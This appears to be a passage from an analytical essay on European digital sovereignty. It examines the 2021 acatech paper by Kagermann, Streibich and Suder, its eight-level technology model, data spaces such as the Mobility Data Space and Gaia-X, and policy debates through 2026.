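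The foreword is more cautious and deals mostly with trust. Streibich uses the example of medicine, where AI could improve diagnosis but needs a solid base of data to learn from. Patients will provide their data only if they believe it is secure and the results will help them. He therefore wants society to discuss the opportunities and risks early, so that people can accept AI and help shape its use. The foreword does not mention the option of rejecting AI, which he includes in his statement in acatech's press release.

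Public trust is a reasonable concern, but it is different from safety. Patients may trust a diagnostic system that makes dangerous mistakes, or refuse one that works well. In the interview and the foreword, Streibich does not discuss how developers should test a powerful model before release, or how they can tell whether it will do what they intend. Nor does he discuss people who use it to cause harm. These omissions are surprising because he expected machines to make more decisions than people, and had just complained that the price of nuclear power left out the cost of an accident. However, his co-authors at the platform did raise questions of security and liability, and a magazine interview leaves little room for detail.

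The gap also affects his argument for independence. The US government restricted Anthropic's models because it feared what people could do with them, and a European model with the same abilities would create the same danger. Its developer and the EU would have to decide who could use it, who should test it first and when to withdraw it. Streibich's warning against too much talk is a reason for them to build quickly, but it doesn't help them decide when to stop.

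## The 2021 paper on digital sovereignty and the case for sharing data

In the bdvb interview, Streibich had raised the problem of Europe's reliance on digital services it does not control. A few months later, he gave a much fuller answer in *Digital Sovereignty*, written with Henning Kagermann, a former head of SAP who had been president of acatech before him, and Katrin Suder, a former state secretary in the German defence ministry. Kagermann, Streibich and Suder (2021) examined digital technology level by level and considered what Europe should build, buy or share.

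The paper's authors, not acatech, are responsible for its contents. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including three from SAP, three from Bosch, and one each from the American companies Qualcomm and Cloudflare. Another was the chief executive of Software AG, whose supervisory board Streibich sat on at the time. None came from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, although much of the paper is about limiting the power of those three companies.

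### What the authors mean by digital sovereignty

Kagermann and colleagues define digital sovereignty as the ability of individuals, businesses and government to choose freely how to carry out the digital transformation and what to prioritize. They think this requires three things. Technology and data must be available even in a crisis, either from within Europe or through guaranteed access. Companies and authorities need people who can evaluate, test and use the technology. And the European single market must allow digital companies to grow. The paper concentrates on technology and data.

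On this definition, the freedom to switch matters more than where a product comes from. A hospital that uses Microsoft's cloud is sovereign if it could move to another provider within a month, unlike a hospital that can never leave its German supplier. The paper therefore rejects protectionism and supports keeping American and Chinese cloud companies in the European market if they follow European rules. It recommends open standards where customers have no real choice, and advises Europe to invest in the next generation of a technology instead of copying the current one.

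The weak point is "guaranteed access", because an American company cannot promise that its government will let it keep a service running. Anthropic's foreign customers discovered this in June 2026.

### The eight levels

The authors divide digital technology into eight levels, numbered 0 to 7, which build on each other.

| Level | Europe's position in 2021 | What the authors proposed |
|---|---|---|
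| 0. Raw materials and intermediate products | Growing dependence on Asia and the United States | Monitor supplies, find second sources, recycle more |
| 1. Components | Strong in sensors, weak in advanced chips | Specialised chips and a European-owned factory to make them |
| 2. Communications infrastructure | Ericsson and Nokia strong, but customers tied to one maker's equipment | Open standards for mobile networks, so that operators can mix suppliers |
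| 3. Infrastructure-as-a-Service (rented computing power and storage) | Microsoft, Amazon and Google dominant | Software that can move between clouds, shared computing centres for AI |
| 4. Platform-as-a-Service (ready-made building blocks for software) | Good business platforms but too many small ones; consumer platforms American | One shared platform for connected factories, a completed single market |
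| 5. European data spaces | Consumer data in American and Chinese hands; industrial data mostly unshared | Data spaces, beginning with transport |
| 6. Software technology | Strong business software; dependence on Windows, Office and smartphone systems | Public purchasing of open-source software in chosen areas |
| 7. European system of laws and values | Good security research, poor coordination | Strong encryption, joint cyber defence, a European digital identity |

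The American cloud companies link several of these levels. A company with its own servers can buy its next ones from a different manufacturer. Once it rents computing power, the provider also offers it databases and AI tools that work only on its own cloud, so leaving becomes harder and harder. The authors conclude that Europe needs sovereignty over networks and cloud infrastructure before it can have it over platforms. This seems too strict, because SAP became a world leader in business software while Europe was weak in cloud infrastructure. But SAP is still exposed if an American cloud provider raises its prices or develops a competing product.

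Their advice on chips is more convincing. In 2021 only TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea could make the most advanced chips, and the authors thought Europe would waste money trying to catch up. Cars and factory machines often need different chips, such as cheap ones that use little power and last for many years. The authors wanted a European-owned factory for chips in the 20-60 nanometre range, which are several generations behind the most advanced. TSMC is now building a factory in Dresden for chips near the advanced end of that range, which will improve Europe's supply, but TSMC owns 70% of the venture.

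The paper also qualifies Streibich's claim in the interview that Europe had no counterweight to American pressure. Kagermann and colleagues name two. ASML supplies two thirds of the lithography machines that chipmakers need, and Europe could restrict access to European business software, such as SAP's, if Washington restricted Windows and Office. Both would be hard to use, because Washington already influences where ASML's machines go, and cutting off SAP's American customers would badly damage one of Europe's few large software companies.

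### Where AI fits in

The model has no separate level for AI. AI appears as processors among the components, as computing centres in the cloud infrastructure, as a service on platforms and as a type of software, and it learns from the data at level 5. The authors say that industry can create new value with AI only if it controls the whole production chain, from chips and data to algorithms and sensors. This is hard to reconcile with their advice not to chase the most advanced chips, which large AI models need.

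As an example of how the levels work together, suppose a machine builder uses readings from its customers' milling machines to train the model that predicts spindle failures.

- The machines' motors may contain magnets made with rare earth metals, most of which come from China (level 0).
- A German company can supply the vibration sensors, but the processors for training the model probably come from Nvidia, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan (level 1).
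- The readings travel over networks that may use equipment from Ericsson, Nokia or Huawei (level 2).
- The machine builder rents computing power from Amazon (level 3) and uses Amazon's database and AI tools because they save months of work (level 4).
- Its customers must agree to share their readings (level 5).
- Its engineers write the model with an open-source software library such as Google's TensorFlow, which the authors say gives Google early insight into what AI developers are doing (level 6).
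- European law applies to the data, but the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand it from Amazon even if the servers are in Frankfurt (level 7).

Some of these dependencies are more urgent than others. The machine builder could carry on for some time without new magnets or processors, but if it lost access to Amazon's cloud, the warnings could stop the same day. It could protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping its own copy of the data and the model, and by making sure its program also runs on another provider's computers. It could also run the finished model on a small computer next to each machine. This is called edge computing, and the authors think German companies are strong in it. Without the cloud, the machine builder could not easily train a new model, but the old one would still give warnings.

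### How a data space works

At level 5, the authors' main example is the Mobility Data Space, which Streibich was helping to set up. Its operator is a neutral non-profit company and does not need to store the data centrally, according to Miethaner, in *Zukunft der Mobilität*. For the milling machines, the same method would work roughly like this:

1. A factory applies to join, and the operator checks its identity.
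2. The factory describes its data in a shared catalogue, for example two years of vibration readings from 40 machines. The readings stay on its own computers.
3. It sets conditions. The readings may be used only to train maintenance models, say, and the recipient must delete them after 90 days.
4. The machine builder finds the entry and accepts the conditions, perhaps for a fee.
5. Both sides run a program called a connector. The connectors check who is asking and what the two sides have agreed, then transfer the readings directly.

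A connector can block data from being sent to anyone who has not accepted the conditions. It has much less control over what happens to the data afterwards, so the factory largely has to rely on the contract and the courts. AI makes this harder because even if the machine builder deletes the readings on time, its model keeps what it learned from them.

Sharing is voluntary, and the expected participants are carmakers, railways, cities, start-ups and research projects. The paper argues for this arrangement over closed data because one company's data is often not enough, and over an American platform because the platform's owner would set the rules and could use everyone's data to build competing services. The paper also expresses the hope that European start-ups will get a chance to establish themselves before they have to compete with the American giants.

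But the big platforms have an advantage that the paper doesn't discuss. Google Maps collects traffic data from people who just want directions, whereas a data space has to ask companies to contribute before it can offer them much in return. Kagermann and colleagues admit that years of efforts to win such commitments for transport had not produced the desired results.

### Gaia-X and the Mobility Data Space up to 2026

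The paper relies heavily on the Franco-German initiative Gaia-X, which appears at levels 3, 4 and 5. Gaia-X had 22 founding members, half of them German and half French. One of them, the French cloud company Scaleway, left in 2021 because it objected to the influence of the big foreign cloud companies.

Gaia-X has scaled back its aims twice. It first gave up on a large federated European cloud and settled for a common framework for exchanging data. In November 2026, El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* reported that Gaia-X was also giving less priority to connecting data spaces, one of its founding promises. The EU recovery money was running out, and Gaia-X had a new chief executive. In 2027, Gaia-X plans to put its existing technology into practical use and apply it to AI agents.

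The previous chief executive, Ulrich Ahle, had already said that data spaces must survive when public money ends. In El Español's *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)* (2026), an October interview, he said the period of financing pilot projects was over. Gaia-X had also expanded into Japan, Korea, Brazil and Canada. Its summit in Vienna the following month attracted 400 people from more than 30 countries, and Austrian teams showed uses in tourism, health and public administration (Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026)). Interest in the idea evidently continues, but a summit demonstration does not show that companies will pay for a service.

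German trials of transport services on Gaia-X technology showed that the approach can work. However, new participants found it hard to join, systems did not fully work together, and the lack of a commercial data space made growth difficult.

The Mobility Data Space is still running but has not become self-supporting. In 2021 acatech handed the project to a new operating company, and German states and further companies joined as partners that October, according to acatech's *Mobility Data Space*. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, describes one use, a cooperation on road safety data that supports the EU's goal of eliminating road deaths. In June 2026 the data space joined the European logistics network ALICE (2026), which noted that the German transport ministry funds the data space. The 2021 paper predicted a comprehensive network for mobility data by the end of 2021.

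In July 2026, the acatech Foundation agreed to work with Gaia-X and the International Data Spaces Association, whose technical design the Mobility Data Space uses. The announcement was titled *Bringing data spaces into practice* (Daily Squib, 2026), which fairly describes the work that remained five years after the paper.

### Is the term too vague?

In *Streit um digitale Souveränität*, Packard notes considerable disagreement about both the meaning and the purpose of "digital sovereignty". *Digital Sovereignty* (2025), a paper from the German internet industry association eco, shows how the term's meaning has shifted. In a 2013 study for the German government, it meant roughly competence in using digital media. Two years later, it meant the ability to act and decide independently in the digital space.

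The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* also calls the idea vague, but suggests making it concrete by asking who should be sovereign over what. The layer model answers "over what" quite well but is less clear about "who", since a company's interests may differ from the state's. For example, a carmaker may want the cheapest cloud contract, while the government may want it to pay more for one that would survive a dispute with Washington.

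On 17 June 2026, Germany and France published a joint definition of digital sovereignty as the capability to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies independently (BMDS, *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität*, 2026). Its criteria, grouped into six dimensions, include data protection, the ability to change supplier and the location of a provider's parent company. This goes further than the 2021 paper, which stressed the freedom to choose between suppliers. But the joint definition is not legally binding, and strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another, so two officials could apply it to the same American cloud service and reach different conclusions.

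### Why would companies share their data?

Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, agrees with Streibich about the value of industrial data. He told Bloomberg TV that German companies of all sizes had a massive amount of it from their buildings, factories and engineering work (Fortune (2025)). In Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025), he and Christian Klein, the head of SAP, argued that Europe's main problem was getting access to this data. Klein wanted to reform the rules on access before building more infrastructure.

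Better rules would help, but they would not give a factory a reason to share. In the milling example, the factory's readings improve the machine builder's product. The factory may have to pay for warnings that its own data made possible, while its competitors get them too. It would probably share in return for money, a discount or free use of the model, but participants in a data space have to agree on such terms themselves. Judging by Ahle's warning, many have not yet done so.

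### Does sovereignty slow companies down?

Busch is much less enthusiastic about European infrastructure. In March 2026 he told the Financial Times that Europe should not slow its use of American AI tools to build its own systems first, and spoke of a possible "disaster" (telecomlive's *CEO of Europe's largest engineering company warns European Commission on AI regulation*). In April he said that most of Siemens' €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden (The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026)). In August he complained that AI models could move on six or eight times in the two years it takes to pass an EU law (trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026)).

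Siemens has a strong interest here because it has a partnership with Nvidia and would have to comply with the rules Busch criticises. When the European Commission made Siemens' chairman an adviser on industrial AI, the Green lawmaker Kim van Sparrentak objected that the company lobbied against technological sovereignty (E&E News' *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*).

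Busch still has a point, because a factory that waits five years for a European model loses five years of experience with AI and may still not get a good model. However, the 2021 paper doesn't call for waiting. The factory could use an American model now and make sure it can switch to another. The June order to Anthropic showed why that precaution is worth some money.

### Cooperation, choice and European preference

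Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, also rejects isolation. He told Reuters that Europe needs its own infrastructure but should keep working with American companies, which have a considerable lead in AI (Techzine's *Digital sovereignty requires cooperation, not isolation*). Like the 2021 paper, he considers the whole supply chain part of digital sovereignty, from rare earths to servers and cables. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, he said real choice was the core of digital sovereignty. The French minister Roland Lescure went further and wanted public purchasing and regulation to favor European suppliers (heise's *European Digital Summit*).

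Their disagreement reveals a gap in the paper's argument. If every authority chooses the best product today, most will choose an American one, and European suppliers may never become good enough to offer an alternative. A preference for European products could help those suppliers grow, but authorities would have fewer options and probably higher costs in the meantime. The 2021 paper recommends strategic public purchasing for chips and open-source software but doesn't explain how much extra a government should pay.

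The European Commission has so far moved closer to the German position. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, reports that the Commission is counting on the use of AI in industry instead of developing its own highly capable models, and that its plans for sovereign clouds do not rule out American companies.

### The paper's influence and the proposals of July 2026

The eco paper of November 2025 is the clearest sign of the 2021 paper's influence. In it, eco quotes the 2021 definition, praises the layer model as appropriate, and uses the model as a starting point for four things companies should examine: the law, their handling of data, the design of the technology and their supply chains. eco adds that sovereignty in one field can conflict with aims in another, for instance when a company needs to send data abroad. It also claims that no European AI products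 are on the market, which overlooks the French company Mistral.

Streibich has made no known statement on AI or digital sovereignty since he left acatech in March 2022, although he may have spoken at events or in the German trade press. It is therefore unclear whether he would still defend everything in the paper.

*Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe* (2026) covers much of the same ground as the 2021 paper but does not list it among its references. Köhler-Geib, the Bundesbank board member, wrote it with Claudia Plattner, head of the federal cybersecurity office, and Kristina Sinemus, digital minister of the state of Hesse. They choose five technologies (chips, cloud and data centres, AI, quantum computing and robotics) and rate most of their measures from 1 to 5 for feasibility and effect. The 2021 paper had no such ratings, so it gave a minister little help in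 deciding where to start.

Both papers accept that Europe will keep using American services. The 2026 paper proposes EU-wide contracts through which public bodies could buy cloud services from three to five European providers, and separate contracts with two or three American ones. It also proposes using other countries' dependence on European technology to negotiate guaranteed supplies of chips.

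They differ most on AI. Köhler-Geib and colleagues propose an "AI Airbus". Two to four countries would each contribute an experienced company and some of the capital, and the EU would then pay this venture to develop a large language model that could compete with the best. They rate the proposal 3 for feasibility and 5 for effect. In 2021, Streibich and his co-authors advised Europe to aim for the next generation of a technology instead of copying the current one. The best models change every few months, so an AI Airbus would have to do more than match those available when it started.

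The 2026 paper also proposes smaller models for particular industries, with scores of 4 for both feasibility and effect. A federal agency would commission the models, and companies would supply training data in return for free use of them. The paper states that it does not cover data in depth, but this proposal addresses the problem of the business case better than anything in the 2021 paper, because a factory would know what it would get for its readings before sharing them.
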